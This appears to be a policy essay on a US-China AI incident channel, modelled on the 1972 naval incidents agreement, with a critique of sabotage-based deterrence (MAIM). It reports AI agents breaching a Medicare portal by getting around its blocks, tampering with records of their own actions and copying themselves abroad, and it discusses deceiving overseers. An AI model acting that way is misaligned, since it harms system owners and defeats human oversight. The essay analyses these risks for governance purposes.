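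The incident channel could become the exception, because a government that used it would have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of a system, perhaps while people were still trying to contain it. The warning might also reveal how capable the system was and invite blame or new sanctions. One such warning would therefore be better evidence of shared fear than all the statements since Bletchley. But none is publicly known to have been sent, and an agreement to set up the channel shows only that both governments want to receive warnings.

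China agreed to an incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, while the Soviet Union took more than two years to accept the American invitation to talks on incidents at sea. The comparison makes the AI talks look better than they are, because the subject had already been under discussion since May and an agreement in principle is much easier to reach than a list of rules. Still, China's quick agreement suggests that Beijing no longer treats every American proposal on AI safety as a trap.

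The two militaries are trying to agree on how to prevent more familiar accidents. Officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They are also working on an accident-prevention memorandum, which Beijing disclosed after the September summit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that the memorandum was still unfinished, partly because members of the Trump administration disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

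## How an AI agreement would operate, and where it differs from rules for ships

The incident channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in September 2026 would do only part of what the 1972 agreement did. The two navies also had rules of conduct, prompt reports and an annual review of what had gone wrong. A mutual safety agreement on AI would need its own version of each, and probably a way for one country to help another stop an escaped system. Researchers have proposed several of these parts, but most of their proposals leave out rules of conduct.

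### Five proposals

The proposal closest to the 1972 agreement is the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set rules for military machines such as drones and uncrewed ships. The American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre came up with the idea. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, suggested the same agreement and modelled it on the 1972 one.

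Scharre and a colleague, Thomas Shugart, discussed draft rules with officials, officers and AI researchers at a Washington workshop in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* lists the questions they considered: how a machine could signal to others how autonomous it is, whether some areas should be closed to autonomous systems, and whether states should declare that their armed machines will never fire first. The draft also covered the 2014 US-China memorandum on military encounters, which seems to leave out uncrewed vessels.

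These rules would apply where the two sides' machines meet, at sea or in the air, so a research model that copied itself out of a data centre would not break them.

Ruhl, who manages a fund that paid for Scharre and Shugart's work, proposes a hotline for civilian and military AI. He bases it on the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement under which the two countries warned each other of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could also require notice of major training runs.

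Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It would have four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up procedures for notice, and consulting after an incident. They model it partly on the US-Chinese maritime agreement of 1998 because such talks can last if they are regular and narrow. But that agreement is also a discouraging precedent, because it contained no rules of conduct.

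Two other proposals expect less from the governments. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons and the two would share some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. A binding agreement would be a bonus. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, Brookings Institution) also proposes a technical exchange without bargaining. It would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

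| Proposal | Precedent | AI covered | Rules of conduct | Notice of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Military machines | Yes | Through military contacts or a hotline |
| AI hotline (Ruhl) | Hotline of 1963 and accidents agreement of 1971 | Civilian and military | No | Yes |
| Risk and incident dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | US-Chinese maritime agreement, 1998 | Civilian and military | No | Yes, with a review afterwards |
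| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | None in particular | Advanced models | Each country sets its own | Some sharing of new threats |
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Networks of national regulators | Advanced models | Perhaps later | Perhaps, for urgent events |

Sheehan's approach would be enough for rules that each state would follow regardless of what its rival did. In an assurance game, the two states would also need commitments clear enough for each to tell whether the other was keeping them.

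### Rules of conduct for laboratories

The 1972 rules prohibited specific things that crews had been doing, such as aiming guns in mock attacks. Negotiators could write rules for AI in the same way, starting from the accidents of 2026. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff let the test continue. A rule could require laboratories to halt a test after such an alert until somebody has explained it. Some of the agents tampered with records of their own actions, so another rule could require records that the system under test cannot change. Laboratories could also be prohibited from giving a model access to its own weights, or to the open internet while its safeguards are off.

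Bans on autonomous replication and deception of overseers specify outcomes that engineers must prevent. These precautions would instead specify what engineers should do, much as the instruction to keep "well clear" specified how captains should avoid a collision. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably think it too early to negotiate even these. But each government could first impose such rules on its own laboratories and publish them, which would fit Sheehan's approach. The two governments could later turn any overlapping rules into an agreement.

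### What should trigger a warning

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggest different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

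Triolo's threshold seems better for loss of control. A system that has copied itself abroad may do no visible harm for days, and by the time a hospital loses power there could be copies in several countries. But the threshold might produce many warnings, most of them trivial. The governments could deal with this by reporting every unauthorised entry to technical staff and only the serious ones to ministers.

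Even Triolo's threshold would miss some cases. A developer that cannot account for every copy of its model should have to say so, even if no foreign computer is known to be affected. An incident may also harm the country that built the system, and foreigners may be the first to know. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent's account of a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. If his account is right, Anthropic was in a position to warn China.

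### Who would answer the call

After 1972, naval officers staffed both ends of the channel. They understood the danger and belonged to the organisation that could order a captain to stop. Neither government has an equivalent for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models, but it has no power over developers, who work with it voluntarily. The White House forced out its new director four days into the job in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but a Chinese official would hesitate to discuss a malfunctioning model with an American spy agency. Bessent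 leads the talks and has the president's confidence, but he has only a small staff at the Treasury. In China, several ministries, the police, the security services and the army all have a claim to the subject, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models.

The 2024 Geneva meeting shows why staffing matters, though accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the discussion turned to trade. Asia Society blames generalist diplomats and White House staff, and adds that the channel did not continue after the American administration changed. On either account, a channel needs permanent technical staff whose jobs do not depend on one president. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

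The channel also works only if officials answer it. Ruhl notes that Chinese officials have ignored crisis lines, including during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. He also reports a success from 2020, when the Pentagon reassured Chinese commanders who feared an American attack. One way to make an answer more likely would be to use the AI channel for minor incidents every month or so. Staff on each side would then know one another, and an official who did not answer in an emergency would be breaking a habit.

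### Review and help with containment

An annual review suited navies because their ships changed little in a year. AI developers release new models every few months, so quarterly meetings would be more useful than yearly ones, which might discuss faults in systems that nobody uses any more. Instead of film of a near-collision, the delegations could examine test records and the written reasoning of the AI agents involved, after companies had redacted trade secrets. The redactions would cause arguments, because the details that explain an accident may also reveal how a company trains its models.

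An AI system that escaped in one country could copy itself to machines in the other, where only that country's government has the legal power to seize them or order their owners to switch them off. In Palisade Research's staged trial, copies reached three more countries in under three hours. An AI agreement would therefore need each country to help the other regain control of a system, whereas the 1972 agreement did not need navies to do this for ships. The country where the system escaped could include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights in its warning, so the other could search for identical files without receiving the model itself. The fingerprint would not match a copy that had altered its weights, so the warning should also describe how the system broke into machines.

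States can also help each other prevent incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the example of the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them. Sharing made sense even between enemies, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

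CSET suggests fail-safe mechanisms and software that supervises other AI as possible modern equivalents of the locks on nuclear warheads. But a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, while a method that makes an AI system obey its operators also makes it more useful to them. CSET acknowledges that sharing such methods could let a rival field military AI sooner. Some tests for dangerous abilities also come close to instructions for building those abilities.

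Sheehan therefore proposes weighing the two effects. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle helps separate easy cases from hard ones. Sharing a method for detecting attempts to copy weights is easy to justify, but sharing a training method that makes agents follow long instructions more reliably is harder. Even the easy cases carry some danger, because a state can be tempted to deploy technology it had been holding back once that technology is safer.

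The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a sensible start, because testing methods reveal less than training methods.

### The Medicare portal

A real accident shows which of these parts matter most. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

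The agent found a flaw that let it send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the site's internal files and created a small test file. Ministers called the impact minor. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the site's defences had refused the agent and that it "found a way around those blocks".

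The dates in the table are Australian.

| Step | Date | Time taken | Rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | | No open internet access for agents without safeguards |
| OpenAI finds out | By 12 August | Six to eight weeks | Monitor tests while they run |
| OpenAI reports it | 10 September | At least four weeks | Send a first report at once and the evidence later |
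| Officials read the report | 11 September | Almost 36 hours | A named contact on duty at all hours |
| Officials confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | Four days | A direct line to the developer's engineers |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | Four more days | A list of who must know, and how soon |

OpenAI sent its report 83 days after the breach, and the portal went offline five days later. The longest delay came before anyone at the company knew about the breach, which OpenAI discovered only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its past tests. A duty to monitor tests might have shortened that delay, but a duty to give notice could not have.

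OpenAI then waited at least four weeks. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The US Navy's instruction on incidents with Russian ships forbids such a delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted the same principle before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

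OpenAI eventually sent the report to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it in a daily check the next afternoon and began testing the claim after the weekend. Australia's signals intelligence agency had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team, which was set for 22 September, 12 days after the email. A channel with staff on both ends would have removed most of this delay.

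If OpenAI had sent a first notice on 12 August to an Australian officer who could act on it within a day, the portal would have gone offline about a month sooner, but still about eight weeks after the breach. How soon notice can help therefore depends on how soon monitoring detects the breach.

The agent had neither copied itself nor, as far as anyone has reported, deceived its overseers. An agreement that required notice only when a laboratory broke the prohibitions on self-copying or deception would not have covered the case, but one that required notice of unauthorised entry would have.

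Australia is also an easy partner. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI might have reported to Washington, where officials could have spent weeks deciding whether to tell Beijing. Any agreement would therefore need a deadline for governments as well as companies. It would probably need confidentiality too. The Australian agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, and two rival governments would surely be more nervous about publicity. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting.

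### Where the naval comparison weakens

When two warships nearly collided, both crews saw it, but a failed AI test may be visible only inside one company, and the company may miss it too. In the Medicare case, officials apparently did not know that an agent had entered their server until OpenAI told them.

Victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own agents. Outsiders can sometimes detect replication too, because copies on other people's machines can leave traces. But outsiders cannot see an AI deceiving its overseers, so the only substitute for a second witness in that case is a law that makes developers report to their own government. Triolo makes domestic reporting the first step because neither government can pass on a warning it never received.

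Governments also have less direct control over AI developers, which are private companies, than over naval captains, who can lose their commands for breaking the rules. This objection is easier to answer, because governments can make companies obey if they want to. China already requires developers to register and test models, though Sheehan notes that its early rules were about controlling information. The American system is looser. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. According to Brown, Bessent said that the administration could still intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. The United States could therefore promise China today that its officials would follow certain rules, but it could not promise with the same confidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would.

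AI systems may disobey, and no law can change that. To some extent the same was true of ships, whose steering could fail and whose officers misjudged distances. Captains kept well clear so that a mistake did not become a collision, and isolating a risky model gives its developer a similar margin. But an AI system, unlike a drifting ship, can look for a way around the rules. The Medicare agent tried one site, failed and went to another. Engineers therefore can't calculate a safe margin once and rely on it. They have to keep attacking their own barriers with their most capable models, which is itself risky.

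The hardest difference is that the two navies could learn from many small incidents, none of which was likely to destroy either country, while a severe loss of control of AI might happen only once. So far, AI has also produced small incidents. The Medicare breach was almost ideal to learn from, since it did little damage and exposed failures at six steps. A low threshold for notice would bring more such cases to the review before the systems involved become more dangerous.

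But the two governments can learn from small accidents only about the dangers these share with large ones, and only about systems that get caught. A system capable of escaping permanently might also be able to hide its preparations, and then the governments would have learned very little about it from earlier reviews. The naval model offers no good solution to this problem. Reviews can make ordinary accidents rarer, but laboratories would have to protect against a catastrophe by taking precautions before they have seen one.

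### What each side could check

Some rules leave evidence that a foreign government could find for itself, while others need access to laboratories, models or records of computer chips.

| Rule | Visible from outside | Needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of incidents | Intrusions that the victim detects | Accidents inside a laboratory, through test records and interviews with staff |
| No unapproved copying | Copies that turn up on other people's machines | Failed attempts, through records of network traffic and of who or what opened the weights |
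| No deception of overseers | Behaviour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and test | Closed or unreleased models, and the records of their reasoning |
| Isolate risky tests | Almost nothing | Inspection of the test environment |
| Give notice of large training runs | Large data centres and their power supply | Records showing what the chips were doing |

Participants in the 2023 workshop met this problem with drones. A remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which Founders Pledge describes as impossible to verify from a distance. The draft rules therefore covered all uncrewed machines, so that an observer would not need to tell the two apart. Negotiators could similarly base AI rules on large data centres instead of on what a model can do. These rules would be easier to check but would have less to do with the danger, because a small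 model can also escape.

The United States could also check China's models more easily than China could check American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open, so American researchers can download and test them as much as they like. The strongest American models are closed, and by July the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese officials would therefore have to take much more on trust. Americans would have the same difficulty with unreleased Chinese models.

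If both states fear the same accident, why check at all? In the assurance game described earlier, a state with the original payoffs refrains only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Suppose it puts the chance at 40%, and then carries out an inspection that would catch a violator half the time and never accuses an innocent state. If the inspection finds nothing, the estimate rises to

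0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

This is enough to make restraint worthwhile. If running the risk alone were more tempting, so that the required trust rose to two thirds, one clean inspection would not be enough, but a second, independent clean inspection would raise the estimate to about 73%. So even quite poor checks can sustain an agreement between states that want it to work, and states should check more when each could gain more by cheating.

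Sheehan thinks dialogue alone can supply some of this evidence. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese statement that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but they could usually tell from a detailed discussion whether the speaker had thought about it. That would help them identify a government that understands the danger, but it would be less useful for detecting one that understands the danger and has decided to take the risk anyway.

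Checking is also useful when no government is cheating. A government can sincerely promise that its laboratories are following the rules and be wrong, because a company has not told it about an accident or has not noticed one. An AI system that deceives its operators could also make their reports false without any person lying. Each government therefore needs to inspect its own laboratories before a rival can put much trust in its assurances.

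Foreign inspectors could steal a laboratory's methods, and learning exactly how far a rival has progressed might encourage a state that is close behind to take more risks. Triolo told VOA that the incident channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Governments might accept a summary of findings from each other's domestic inspectors for rules against unapproved copying, since a violator gains almost nothing. A limit on AI that improves itself would be much more tempting to break, so such a summary would probably not be enough.

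## The coercive alternative: threatening a rival's dangerous AI project

A state that hopes to dominate its rivals by letting AI improve itself may cheat on any agreement that those rivals cannot check closely. Some strategists would therefore threaten to wreck such a project. The best-known scheme is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to disable any foreign AI project that seems to threaten their survival, and they want governments to turn this impulse into an orderly system of deterrence in which each side draws a coercive red line for the other.

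### From detection to restraint

Each state would have to find out what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors would watch mainly for an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks's example is a project in which thousands of AI systems do all the research. He expects this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

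The state would then warn its rival which activities it would sabotage. If the rival went ahead, the state would begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the state whether harsher ones are necessary.

A state has less reason to start a dangerous AI project if it expects a rival to disrupt it. The threat of disruption also gives each state leverage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that advanced projects are easy to disrupt for now because their data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

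The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its data centres.

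### Where the scheme relies on fear

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that losing control of AI would endanger everyone, but they do not expect states to keep a treaty unless it is backed by force, because the potential gain from breaking it is too large. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use it peacefully. A government that fears a rival's victory more than an accident has a reason to hurry. They add that wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

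The threat also depends on fear. A state will risk war over a foreign data centre only if it is very afraid of what the project there may produce, and its rival must know this to take the threat seriously. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that MAIM would work only if the main governments already believed in it.

A government that threatens a rival's AI project because it fears losing control of AI also has a reason to restrain its own laboratories. If it feared only the rival's victory, it would sabotage the rival and keep racing. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also limit its own in return for an American slowdown. If he is right, the governments most likely to carry out the threat are also good candidates for a mutual safety agreement.

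Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with escaped AI agents under nonproliferation, the part of their strategy that aims to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, rather than under deterrence. This makes sense, because a threat cannot deter an escape that no government chose.

### Unclear triggers

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weakest on the trigger, the line a rival must cross to provoke an attack. A trigger works only if the rival has to cross it to reach its goal and the other side can see when that happens. But developers automate their research gradually. A foreign government would struggle to check a figure such as Anthropic's estimate that its model led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, and it could not say what percentage would justify an attack.

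Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the plan for getting them is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by making a threat, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out that threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that triggers need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test that threshold. But vague threats are probably better at deterring a sudden, visible act than a gradual, hidden one. Everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand over its research to AI without outsiders noticing.

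MIRI would move the trigger to an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would mean forgoing or delaying some of the benefits of AI.

### Hidden, hardened and dispersed projects

*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites, so a dangerous project may eventually not need a large data centre that a rival can find and attack. Delaney's review answers that computing power is still highly concentrated. A state that moved its projects underground or dispersed them would also lose time and money, and its rivals could use that time to catch up.

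Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney likewise suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and makes cyberattacks more effective. This advice conflicts with preventing loss of control. Many of the barriers that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out thieves and make it harder for an AI system to send out its own weights. A government cannot easily let in a rival's hackers while keeping out all others.

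### A rival that doubts the threat

A rival may doubt that sabotage would work. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to the rival, and trying loses it 20 points whether or not it wins. If sabotage stops the project with probability q, the attempt is worth 100(1 − q) − 20 points, so sabotage deters the rival only if it works more than 80% of the time. If winning is worth 1,000 points, sabotage has to work more than 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but deterrence is so difficult for the same reason when the prize is as large as world dominance.

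MIRI doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Developers can restart training from a saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the small sample of war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects without stopping either. A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but that would make war more likely.

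Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related objection that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but here they are defending a more modest goal than preventing the project.

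A rival may also doubt that a state would dare to act. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences. He and the defenders of MAIM think a state could prove it is serious by escalating gradually. But a state that does so is already attacking its rival, so its original warning has failed to deter.

### Escalation to war

If cyberattacks stopped working against well-protected projects, only the threat of missiles would remain. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system there. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI strength as they count planes or missiles, so two states might go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

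Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would be worse if states attacked without prior warnings and agreed steps. This is a good argument for MAIM over a race with no rules, but it does not show that threats are safer than a mutual safety agreement when the two governments are willing to make one. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

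Delaney gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three personal estimates:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that, if so, China will attack American AI projects effectively;
- a 60% chance that the United States will then back down.

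The 25% figure is a rough judgement, especially because he also thinks China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The first estimate depends on whether one country could get far enough ahead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions this because the two countries' AI capabilities are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that fully automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are wrong, China has much less reason to risk a war over an American data centre.

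### One accident under three regimes

A threat meant to prevent dangerous projects may also change what a government does after an accident. There is no evidence on this yet from the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up, so the argument is based on the two governments' incentives.

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that a model has copied itself to servers in several countries, including China. Washington can warn Beijing at once, or keep quiet and search for the copies alone. The escape does 4 points of damage to the United States if China helps contain it and 10 if China does not. Disclosure adds 2 points of damage through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Washington keeps quiet, Beijing has an even chance of finding out anyway. The table shows the expected damage to the United States, again with invented numbers.

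| Regime | Warn at once | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual safety agreement without penalties | 4 + 2 = 6 | 10 + half of 2 = 11 |
| Threat to punish the accident (penalty of 20) | 4 + 2 + 20 = 26 | 10 + half of 22 = 21 |
| Agreement that penalises only concealment (penalty of 20) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 10 + half of 22 = 21 |

Under an agreement without penalties, Washington sends Beijing a warning and a fingerprint of the model's weights, and Chinese officials shut down the servers they find running copies of the model. If Beijing has instead threatened to punish dangerous AI projects, it would learn from the same warning which laboratory to punish and would have proof that the laboratory's model was dangerous. Washington therefore keeps quiet, and the copies in China go on running.

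The threat can harm China too. If a warning also reduces the damage in China from 10 points to 4, China loses 6 points whenever its threat leads Washington to hide an accident. The threat could still benefit China by making American laboratories more careful, but it would have to prevent more than 60% of accidents, because a hidden accident does China two and a half times as much harm as a reported one.

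The better a state's chance of keeping an accident secret, the smaller the penalty it will risk by reporting it. If Beijing has a 50% chance of discovering the accident, Washington keeps quiet once the penalty exceeds 10 points. That threshold rises to 58 points if Beijing is 90% likely to find out, and falls to 4 if it has no chance of finding out. Even a mild threat could therefore stop governments from reporting AI systems that deceive their overseers, because outsiders can hardly ever detect such systems.

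A penalty for concealment matters most when a government thinks it needs no help. Suppose an accident does 4 points of damage whether or not Beijing knows about it. Without a penalty, Washington loses 5 points by keeping quiet and 6 by warning Beijing, so it says nothing. A concealment penalty of more than 2 points reverses this choice. The penalty could lead governments to report small accidents to the review, where engineers can learn from them. It would not deter them from hiding accidents that nobody else could discover, so they would also need domestic inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

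Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter projects that risk losing control of AI. They do not propose sabotaging a laboratory because one system escaped, but an escape is evidence of that risk. A government about to warn a rival of an escape could not be sure how the frightened rival would use the warning.

Companies may stay silent about incidents even without being threatened. OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, although Australia had not threatened sabotage. Such a threat would give a company's government another reason to delay disclosure. After 1972, the US Navy kept its conversations about incidents separate from formal diplomatic protests, and a channel for discussing AI incidents would need a similar separation.

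### Combining threats with agreements

Threats are best suited to a deliberate bid for advantage, because a government that chose to start a project can also choose to stop it. They work better when both sides can see what would trigger them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty with such a trigger. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Models above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. The ban would be very strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

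The coalition would locate AI chips and check how their owners used them. It would respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a superintelligence project "if needed". Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge how much research a laboratory has automated. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, over time, better algorithms make models trained with the same amount of computing power more capable, so the coalition might have to change its limits. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

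A mutual safety agreement should not punish a laboratory for an accident that happened even though it followed the rules. The victim needs early warning and help with containment, which punishment would not provide.

A combination is more useful when a state knowingly accepts a risk to others. A ministry might, for example, let a laboratory skip the agreed isolation of a dangerous test to save a month. Nobody wants the system to escape, so both countries still need the incident channel if it does. But the ministry chose the risk, and a penalty might have changed its mind. The penalty should be much smaller if the state reports the escape promptly. In the example above, if an escape caused by neglect carried a penalty of 5 points when reported and 20 when concealed, warning Beijing would still be the better choice, with a loss of 11 points rather than 21.

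American aviation has a similar arrangement. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report a violation have usually been able to avoid a penalty, provided the violation was unintentional. A regulator can determine whether it was. Between the United States and China, the injured country would probably be the judge, and it might call an honest mistake neglect. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which precautions a laboratory must take, and by limiting the penalty to something like suspending technical cooperation. Warnings would have to continue during the suspension, since another accident might happen before they settled their dispute.

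Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to come before inspections, because states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. *Against racing to AGI* says that threats could give states time to cooperate, but warns that too much hostility could destroy the cooperation. China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026 without any public American threat to sabotage its laboratories, so such threats are not always necessary to start talks. But the channel required little of either government. Opening a laboratory to foreign inspectors would be a much larger concession, and Beijing or Washington might refuse to make it without stronger pressure.
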